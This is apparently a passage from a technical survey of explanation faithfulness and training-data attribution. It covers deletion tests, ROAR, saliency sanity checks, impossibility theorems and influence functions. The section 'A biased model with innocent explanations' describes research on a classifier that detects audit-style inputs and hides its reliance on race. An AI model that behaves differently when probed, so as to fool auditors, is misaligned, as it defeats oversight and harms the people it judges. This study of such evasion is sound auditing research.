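Validity concerns whether the changed inputs resemble the training data. Setting an applicant's late payments to zero is probably valid, since many applicants have never paid late, but setting income to zero may not be if everyone in the training data had an income. The model's output may then reflect how it handles unfamiliar inputs instead of how it uses income. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradients lack agreement, because the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of a removal, and that occlusion and SHAP lack validity with the usual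 baselines. Their definition suits their own model, whose training gave it a valid baseline, but it is also useful for other models because it separates two kinds of failure that need different remedies.

### Deleting the top-scored features

The most common tests delete features and watch the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two such measures. They treat an explanation as a set of features R, usually the ones with the highest scores, and write f for the probability of the class that the model predicted:

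comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness counts in an explanation's favour because it means the model needed the features the explanation identified, and low sufficiency also does because it means those features were enough for the prediction.

Suppose a bank's model considers whether an applicant has a steady job, a guarantor and existing debt. This applicant has all three, and the model gives approval a probability of 0.80. One attribution method gives the job the highest score, and another gives it to the guarantor. To compare them, an engineer runs the model on four altered applications:

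| What the application contains | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| Job, guarantor and debt (the original) | 0.80 |
| Guarantor and debt | 0.30 |
| Job and debt | 0.70 |
| Job only | 0.75 |
| Guarantor only | 0.90 |

For the job, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. For the guarantor, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. The job scores better on comprehensiveness, and the guarantor scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better. Both results are correct, because in this model debt greatly hurts an applicant without a job, while a guarantor helps an applicant without debt more than a job does. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank a pair of explanations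 in opposite orders.

For long texts, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. On film reviews, random scores had an average comprehensiveness of 0.06, attention weights 0.13, gradients 0.14 and LIME 0.19. Ranking the three methods by their agreement with the passages that people had marked as evidence reverses their order, with attention weights first and LIME last.

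A serious weakness of these tests is that a high score can come from how the model behaves on reviews with their key words missing, which no user would submit and which look unlike anything in the model's training data. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by adding a wrapper that detects such fragments and changes the model's confidence on them. On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier performed exactly as before on complete reviews and the explanations of those reviews were essentially unchanged. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

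The choice of baseline, meaning the values that replace removed pixels, also affects which explanation method does best. In image tests, researchers replace the highest-scored pixels step by step and measure how fast the class's score falls. In the linear case that *Back to the Baseline* analyses, gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion do best on this test if zeros replace the pixels, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad do best if the test adds random noise instead. The reverse test, called insertion, starts from an image made only of baseline values and restores the highest-scored pixels first. Its rankings were more stable across eleven baselines, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside what the network had learned to handle. None of the existing baselines the paper tested both removed the information and kept the image natural.

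### Deleting and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove this problem by retraining. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-scored share of pixels in each image, for example 50%, with the average colour.
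3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the method's score.

An experiment with random deletions showed why retraining mattered. The original network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after 90% of the pixels were deleted at random. Networks trained on pictures with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the pictures, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

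Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random scores and often did worse. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The two methods that did far better were SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients.

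Retraining also causes problems, because the scores describe the original network and not the retrained one. Suppose a bank's model relies only on whether the applicant has a job, but the applicants in the data who have a job are exactly those who have a guarantor. An attribution that singles out the job is correct. If an engineer deletes the job field and retrains, the new model can use the guarantor instead, so accuracy stays the same and the correct attribution gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundant features could hide a drop in accuracy, and tested several levels of deletion for that reason. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels also give the retrained network new clues. For example, the network may recognize a bird from the shape of the hole left by the deleted pixels.

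Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised 2026) raise a more damaging objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet one type of blur improved the average ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons and another did so in 76. A later version of the test, ROAD, had the same bias. This is probably because blurring groups the deleted pixels into large connected holes, which destroy more of a picture than scattered ones. Networks retrained on bird photographs reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were deleted at random, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. The same effect may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

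Song and colleagues also prove that a map with no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than a map that describes the model perfectly. Suppose the correct label always equals feature 1, and different models rely on feature 1 or feature 2. A perfect map marks whichever feature the model uses. A map that marks feature 1 for every model contains no information about the model, but it gets the better score because deleting feature 1 always destroys the information about the label. ROAR therefore measures which features are informative in the data, which may not be the ones the model uses.

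### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if an explanation describes what a model learned, it should change when the model loses what it learned. In their parameter test, they replaced a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new attribution maps with the originals. In their label test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled image labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

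Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed in the parameter test, even after every layer was random. Such maps cannot help debug a network, because they look much the same when the network is broken. Adebayo and colleagues also found that these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. A map may therefore look convincing only because it traces the object.

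The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. But when they ranked pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that the choice of random numbers also matters.

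The parameter test can reveal that a method is bad, but passing it doesn't show that the method is good, since a program that used the model's parameters to generate meaningless noise would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reran the test on a new image model, found that the maps changed a great deal, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This conclusion goes too far, because the result shows only that the maps depend on the model's parameters.

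### Planting a known cause

Most tests have to work without knowing the correct attribution scores. *XAI-Units* (2025), which applies unit tests to attribution methods, notes that the usual metrics therefore give only a rough comparison between methods. One remedy is to build a model whose reasons are known in advance. For example, an engineer might add a small mark to every training photograph of one class, so that the network can learn the mark as a shortcut. The engineer then confirms that removing the mark changes the network's answer, and checks whether the attribution method gives the mark a high score. The first check is essential because the network may not use the mark, in which case a low score is correct.

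Planted causes can also show whether a test of faithfulness works. Hooker and colleagues generated data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label, then ranked those four last in importance. When they deleted features in ranked order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they had deleted all 12 uninformative features.

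Tests with planted causes are limited because those causes are usually simple. A method that finds a mark in the corner of a photograph may still fail on a model that combines many weak clues. It may also fail on a model that behaves differently on altered inputs.

### A biased model with innocent explanations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that used only race to predict whether defendants would reoffend. LIME found this planted cause. For one defendant, it gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and the other features coefficients of zero.

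They then built a second classifier that decided by race for real defendants but switched to an irrelevant feature when an input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP both run a model on altered inputs, so most of the outputs they analysed were based on the irrelevant feature. For the same defendant, LIME now gave race a coefficient of 0.0 and the irrelevant feature 0.42. The irrelevant feature ranked first in LIME's explanations for every defendant in the test data, although the new classifier made exactly the same decisions about them as the first, racist classifier.

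SHAP was harder to fool. The version built against SHAP displaced race from first place for 84% of defendants with one irrelevant feature and for 67% with two. It also reproduced the biased decisions less exactly, matching them in 91% of cases. Slack and colleagues say SHAP was harder to fool because of its local accuracy axiom, which tends to spread credit over several features.

The classifier did depend on the irrelevant feature when given the artificial inputs, and LIME's regression described that dependence correctly. But the explanation was not valid for real people, because those inputs revealed nothing about how the classifier treated them. A deletion test that used the same kind of altered input could also accept the misleading explanation. *SHLIME* (2025) studies how to defend LIME and SHAP against such classifiers when customers and regulators can query a model but cannot inspect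 it.

### Why the tests disagree

Plain gradients pass the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues but do no better on ROAR than random importance scores. These results are compatible, since gradients can depend on a network's parameters without identifying the pixels that carry the most information about the label. Tests often give differing results in this way. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and the method that one metric ranked highest often came last on another. They recommend using several metrics and reporting where the results differ.

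Reporting disagreements between metrics is sensible, but it doesn't settle which metric to follow. Shanklin and colleagues argue that metrics conflict partly because they define faithfulness differently, and not only because of measurement error. The phrase "accurately represents the model's behaviour" doesn't specify which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses count in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results, so each test makes these choices in its own way. On this view, the choice of metric has to be justified by what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to remove a model's reliance on a suspicious feature has reason to care about comprehensiveness, which measures what happens when the feature is removed. Sufficiency is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a short list of reasons was enough to produce a decision.

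Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and a critic will always find an input where it fails. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, and deciding how much faithfulness is enough for practical use. A bank might claim that its attribution scores predict the effect of removing any one field to within 0.05 for applicants like last year's. This claim is much narrower than "this explanation is faithful", but an auditor could check it.

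## What input scores cannot establish

Attribution scores can be faithful and still leave open questions that their readers often have. Suppose an auditor confirms that a bank's scores correctly predict the effect of removing any one field from an application. An applicant still can't tell from the scores whether earning a little more would help, a regulator can't tell whether the reasons would stay the same if the model were retrained, and an economist can't tell whether low income leads to default.

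### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Model A, which approves applicants with both of two features, and model B, which approves applicants with either, get the same Shapley values. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result, which covers every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. The second is a form of linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

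To see the problem, take a bank model that uses only income, with a baseline income of 60,000. An applicant earns 40,000. Here are two versions of the model, with straight lines between the listed points:

| Income (thousands) | 35 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first version | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Output of the second version | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Because of completeness, the score for income is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 in both versions, but a small raise would help the applicant under the first version and hurt them under the second. An engineer could also give the score any other value by changing the output at 60, without changing the output near 40.

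The general proof likewise fixes the model's behaviour near the input, then changes its behaviour farther away until the score reaches a chosen value. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because in a model that sums one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Two conditions have to hold. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the question is about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the bent versions. Purely linear formulas do not meet the second condition, but neural networks whose neurons turn negative sums into zero do, because they can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces.

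Now suppose someone has to decide from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls with income. Call their lowest probability of being right about any rising model the specificity, and their lowest probability of being right about any falling model the sensitivity. The theorem is that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A rising model and a falling model can have identical scores, so anyone who sees only the scores must answer "falling" with the same probability p for both. They are right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p. The average of these is 1/2, the same as for a coin toss.

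This theorem concerns what one cannot infer from the scores of an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Later papers have misreported it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties.

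A feature with a score of zero can still affect the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule made no difference to patients' survival. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a feature's contributions can cancel out. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, and an input has both. Adding a feature first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero, yet removing either feature would change the output from 0 to 1.

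### How much the worst case matters

The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models that a network could represent, and scores may be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. One family of models they analysed includes f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the output increases with x if a is above 1/2. With a baseline whose mean is zero and whose mean square is between 1/2 and 1, the score is positive only if a exceeds a threshold greater than 2. The score therefore has the wrong sign for at least 29% of these very simple models.

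They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used each method to answer two questions about individual features: whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

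Both questions were about small changes (within 10% of a feature's range in the reported results), which suit gradients better than methods that compare an input with a distant baseline. The experiments show that people shouldn't use SHAP values to decide what to change, though the values may still be right about how an output differs from the baseline.

The theorem does not apply to methods that lack either of the two properties. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores a language model's representations and weights, lacks both. It only compares scores with each other, so adding 5 to every score changes their sum but nothing that the method computes. A method that the theorem does not cover may still be inaccurate, and gradients also did no better than guessing in many of the experiments.

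Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model to answer it. If an applicant who earns 40,000 wants to know how a raise would change the result, the bank can run the model with a few higher incomes. This approach has a guarantee if an engineer knows a limit on how fast the output can change, because an output that changes noticeably at one point must also change at nearby points, and enough random trials will find some of them. For a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so nobody could check all the pixels of a photograph together this way.

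### Equally good models with different scores

In the earlier bank data, a steady job and a guarantor always go together, so x₁ = x₂ for every applicant. The formulas x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 therefore make identical predictions on this data. For an applicant with both features and a baseline of zero, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the scores (1, 0) for the first formula, (0, 1) for the second and (1/2, 1/2) for the third. Each pair of scores is faithful to its own formula. The data provides no reason to prefer one formula, but the explanation depends on which one the bank uses.

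This is an example of the Rashomon effect, where many models predict equally well but work differently. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Caraker and colleagues turned the problem into a theorem about rankings. They give each feature j an overall importance φⱼ(f) in a model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties of a ranking:

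- Faithful: it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- Stable: it is the same for every model.
- Complete: for every pair of features, it puts one above the other. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

The proof assumes that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j has the higher importance in one model and k does in another. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also places j above k for the model in which k has the higher importance, so it is not faithful to that model. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful.

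The theorem's practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If the two features have unequal scores in one model, swapping them inside that model produces an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. Across random training runs, each feature should then rank higher half the time.

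Correlation alone does not make rankings unstable, though. If the guarantor field were a slightly inaccurate copy of the job field, and only the job affected repayment, every good model might rank the job first. The paper's title refers to collinearity, meaning features that closely track each other, but the argument requires something closer to symmetry between them. Instability still appears to be common in practice. Caraker and colleagues found it in 68% of 77 public datasets.

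Their solution is to give up completeness. An engineer trains many models with different random seeds, averages the importance scores, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. In the example, the scores from an even mix of x₁ and x₂ models average to (1/2, 1/2). On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, two features swapped ranks between training runs 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% of the time with averages of 25 models. Close pairs need more models. If two features' average scores differ by only 0.15 of the standard deviation of that difference, keeping the error rate at 5% takes about 120 models by their formula.

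The averages describe what models of this type tend to learn from the data, and may be wrong for the model the bank uses. If that model is x₁, equal scores for the job and the guarantor are wrong, because the model refuses people only for lacking a job. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and for debugging a particular model they recommend reporting its own scores with a warning about instability.

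*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) ranks one feature above another only if that order holds for every sufficiently accurate model. A useful partial ranking remained in its experiments, but the set of accurate neural networks may be too large to estimate.

Input scores depend on the type of model as well as the random seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between their SHAP values was below 0.5. The SHAP values of tree-based models mostly agreed with each other and disagreed with those of linear models. For one defendant rated high-risk, a tree-based model's explanation attributed the rating mainly to prior convictions, while a linear model's attributed it mainly to age.

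Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement, but model type cannot be the only cause. The formulas x₁ and x₂ are both linear, and Caraker and colleagues found reversals after retraining the same type of model. The definition of "same predictions" covers only yes-or-no decisions, so some disagreement may come from differences in the probabilities the models assign.

### Different methods on the same model

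Different attribution methods can also give conflicting scores for the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The interviewees objected when methods differed on which features ranked highest, on the order of those features, or on whether a feature counted for or against the result. They did not mind differences in the numbers alone, since different methods use different scales.

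Krishna and colleagues then measured these conflicts for six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top eleven words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same large patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

On tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Han and colleagues later found that gradients and integrated gradients return different quantities even for a weighted sum, which helps explain the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey accordingly treat the choice between conflicting explanations as a choice of assumptions.

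In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners pairs of explanations for predictions about criminal defendants. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient × input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of fidelity. The numbers are small, but they suggest that few participants checked which explanation was true of the model.

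Some researchers try to reduce the disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to a model's training objective. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree, without changing the model. It traces conflicts elsewhere to differences in how methods fill in missing features and divide the credit for interactions. Agreement makes explanations easier to use, but *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that methods can agree closely and still all be wrong.

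### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model in order to learn about whatever it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful:

1. Tests of reliability compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes.
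2. Tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model.
3. Neither comparison involves the causes and mechanisms that produced the outcomes.
4. Passing both tests therefore cannot show that the explanation describes those causes and mechanisms.

They support the argument with three cases. In the first, from 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Attribution maps highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which. The maps were faithful, since swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches. But the markers mattered only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

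Testing at new hospitals exposed that problem, but it would not expose a misleading clue that holds everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones during the scan. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on signs of disease then make the same predictions for every available patient, so comparing their accuracy cannot tell them apart. Scanning a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the difference, but someone has to arrange that scan deliberately, and must already know enough about the disease to distinguish it from the posture. Similarly, the formulas x₁ and x₂ both fit the data perfectly, so the data cannot show whether the job or the guarantor makes people repay.

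In the last case, the model gives the right output for every possible input. Oh and Jin point out that it may still compute that output by steps unlike those in nature. Their point is convincing for mechanisms but less so for input scores, which only describe how the output depends on the input. If a model were right about every input, including combinations that only an experiment could produce, it would also be right about what happens when someone changes an input. But nobody could know it was right about those combinations without evidence from experiments, so the main conclusion stands.

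One reply is to build causal knowledge into the model, so that a faithful explanation has to reflect the real causes. Oh and Jin answer that the explanation then only repeats the causal knowledge that the model's designer put in. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that existing theory or new experiments give some reason to take those hypotheses seriously.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan identified a similar difficulty in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She argues that the main obstacle to learning from a neural network is usually a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the network's complexity. She calls this lack link uncertainty. A model with little such evidence can show how something might come about, but explaining how it actually does requires stronger evidence. In the X-ray case, doctors already know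 why an infection would cloud the lungs, but nothing comparable connects the disease to a marker on the film.

On this view a faithful attribution is still useful. Sullivan says a model's inner details matter less than the high-level features it relies on, and attributions can help identify those features so that scientists can check them against other evidence.

Some scores reflect the data as well as the model. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that methods such as conditional Shapley values can reveal associations in the world, but that identifying causes requires further assumptions. When such a method gives credit to a feature that the model ignores, the score is misleading about the model but correctly indicates that the feature helps predict the outcome.

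## Tracing an output to training data

Input scores treat the trained model as fixed. To learn how a particular training example affected an output, one can retrain the model without that example and compare the outputs. If a bank's model learned from a million old loans, testing each one would take a million training runs, so most methods try to predict the result of retraining without doing it.

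### Influence and similarity

A training example can strongly affect an output without resembling it, so the common method of searching the training data for something similar can miss important sources. The similar examples it finds may have added nothing that the model hadn't learned elsewhere. Suppose a very simple model is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 and outputs their mean, 4. Removing 3, the example most similar to the output, moves the mean only to 4.33, while removing 10, the least similar, moves it to 2.

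Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found that many training images of 7s made a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s less confident that a new image of a 7 was a 7. The classifier treated these images as very unlike the new one. A comparison of pixels wrongly suggests that every 7 in the training data helps the classifier recognise the new 7 and that every 1 hurts.

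For text, the usual similarity search is BM25, a keyword method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 never runs the model, so it would return the same documents even if the model was not trained on them. Even when a language model is designed to retrieve similar training text, retrieval alone does not show that the text influenced the answer.

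Finding training text similar to an output is sometimes enough. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish contributive attribution, which means finding the data that shaped a model's behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which means finding sources that support an output. A reader who wants to check an answer needs a supporting source, whether or not the model learned from it.

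### The influence function

Koh and Liang brought the influence function into machine learning from statistics, where it was already a classic tool. It estimates how an output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, and call the new best parameters θ_ε:

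θ_ε = argmin over θ of R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The influence function follows in four steps:

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
2. For small ε, the new parameters are close to θ̂, where ∇R is zero. So ∇R(θ_ε) is approximately H(θ_ε − θ̂). Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how quickly the slope of R changes as the parameters change.
3. Solving for the change in the parameters gives θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
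4. Multiplying by the gradient of the output f with respect to the parameters, and dividing by ε, gives the influence of z on the output:

influence = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The predicted change in the output is therefore −1/n times the influence.

In this formula, the gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) describes how the example pulls on the parameters, and the pull tends to be strong for outliers that the model fits badly. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters. If they hardly constrain the parameters in some direction, a weak pull can move the parameters a long way. The gradient ∇f determines whether this movement affects the output.

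For the model that outputs a mean, the loss on an example z is (θ − z)²/2, because the mean is the value of θ that minimises the average of these losses. The gradient is θ − z and the Hessian is 1. At θ̂ = 4, the influence of 10 is therefore 6, and the formula predicts that removing it will change the mean by −6/4 = −1.5, whereas the true change is −2.

| Removed | Predicted change in the mean | True change |
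|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.67 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 3 and 10 | −1.25 | −2.5 |

The formula ranks the single examples correctly but predicts only three quarters of each change. With n examples, it predicts a fraction (n − 1)/n of the change in a mean, so the error almost vanishes in a large dataset. The effect of removing a group is harder to predict. The formula predicts only half the true change from removing 3 and 10 together, because it adds up their separate effects without accounting for the greater weight of each remaining number once both are gone.

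Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, proposed an approximation for groups that came closer to the true effects in linear models. In the example of the mean, the predicted fall after removing 3 and 10 rises from 1.25 to 1.875 when the approximation keeps one more term.

The influence function works well for simple models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of digits and took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified image. They retrained the model without each of these in turn, and the actual changes in loss on the misclassified image closely matched the predictions.

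### What breaks in neural networks

The derivation assumes that training ends at a single true minimum. A neural network usually has many minima, and engineers often stop training before it reaches any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the resulting difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

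- Starting point: the formula describes a small move from the finished model, while retraining starts again from random parameters and may end at a different minimum.
- Damping: the Hessian of a network often has no inverse, so researchers add a term that makes it invertible. This term also penalises moving far from the current parameters.
- Unfinished training: if the network had not finished learning, some of the change after retraining comes from the extra training rather than from the missing example.
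- Linear approximation: the formula assumes that the effect of removing an example is proportional to the effect of slightly reducing its weight.
- Computation: the Hessian is too large to invert exactly, so computers approximate the result.

On images of digits, Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with retraining from scratch for five networks. The rank correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.12, so the estimates were almost useless for predicting the results of retraining. The starting point, damping and unfinished training caused most of the mismatch.

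Bae and colleagues found that the influence estimates are quite good approximations of a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It is the result of adjusting the trained network to do worse on one example while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. Its rank correlations with the influence estimates were between 0.52 and 0.99.

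Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately measure something other than what people expected, rather than being fragile, as earlier critics had said. This defence is fair for someone looking for mislabelled examples, which the adjustment can also reveal. It doesn't help an author who wants to know what a model would have written if its developers had never used her book.

Randomness is a further problem, because retraining on exactly the same data can also change the output. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show that the average squared error of any prediction about a retrained model has two parts:

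average of (prediction − output)² = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output

No attribution method can reduce the variance, because it doesn't come from the choice of data. One can average over many training runs to study the training procedure. To study a particular model, one can instead fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and ask how that model would have turned out with different data. Ilyas and Engstrom call the second approach single-model attribution.

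### Other ways to score training examples

Leaving out one example at a time has the same weakness as occlusion. If a model can learn a fact from either of two newspaper reports, both reports get a score of zero. Data Shapley applies Shapley values to training examples and would give each report half the credit. Zhang and colleagues point out that an exact calculation would require training a model on every subset of the data.

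Datamodels work like LIME, but the investigator removes random sets of training examples instead of parts of the input, and trains a new model each time. TRAK approximates this method with far fewer trained models. It treats the network as a simpler model for which the calculation is tractable, and compresses the gradients by random projection.

TracIn follows the training run itself. To a first approximation, a training step that uses an example z lowers the loss on a test case by

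η ∇L(test)ᵀ ∇L(z)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. TracIn adds up these products over the run. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z helped with the test case, and if they point in opposite directions it hurt.

This sum ignores how later steps change the effect of earlier ones. In the example of the mean with a learning rate of 0.1, each later step shrinks an earlier shift in the parameter by 10%, so only about 35% of the shift is left after ten steps. Unrolling methods track these changes. For ordinary gradient descent, they multiply the effect of a step by (I − ηH) for each step that follows, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian at that later step.

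The attribution formula has to match the training procedure. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing unrolling methods assume ordinary gradient descent, while developers train most modern models with AdamW, an optimiser that carries momentum from step to step and scales each parameter's update separately. The paper derives a version for AdamW and compares its scores with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2, a small language model, the new version raised the rank correlation between scores and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate tested. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Errors also built up as more training steps followed the one that left out the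 example.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the influence function exactly for a particular training run. It fixes everything random about the run, then works backwards through the saved training steps and adds up the effect of each example's weight at every step. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom retrained the model many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the training data, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on a test case. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

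These are by far the best results for predicting the effects of removal, but the method has limits. Its predictions get worse as more data is removed, and the drop is clear at 20%. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of examples have well-behaved effects, and many standard procedures must be adjusted to meet this condition. Explaining each output also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That came to 15 minutes for the image classifier, but it would be prohibitive for a large language model trained from scratch.

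### Reaching large language models

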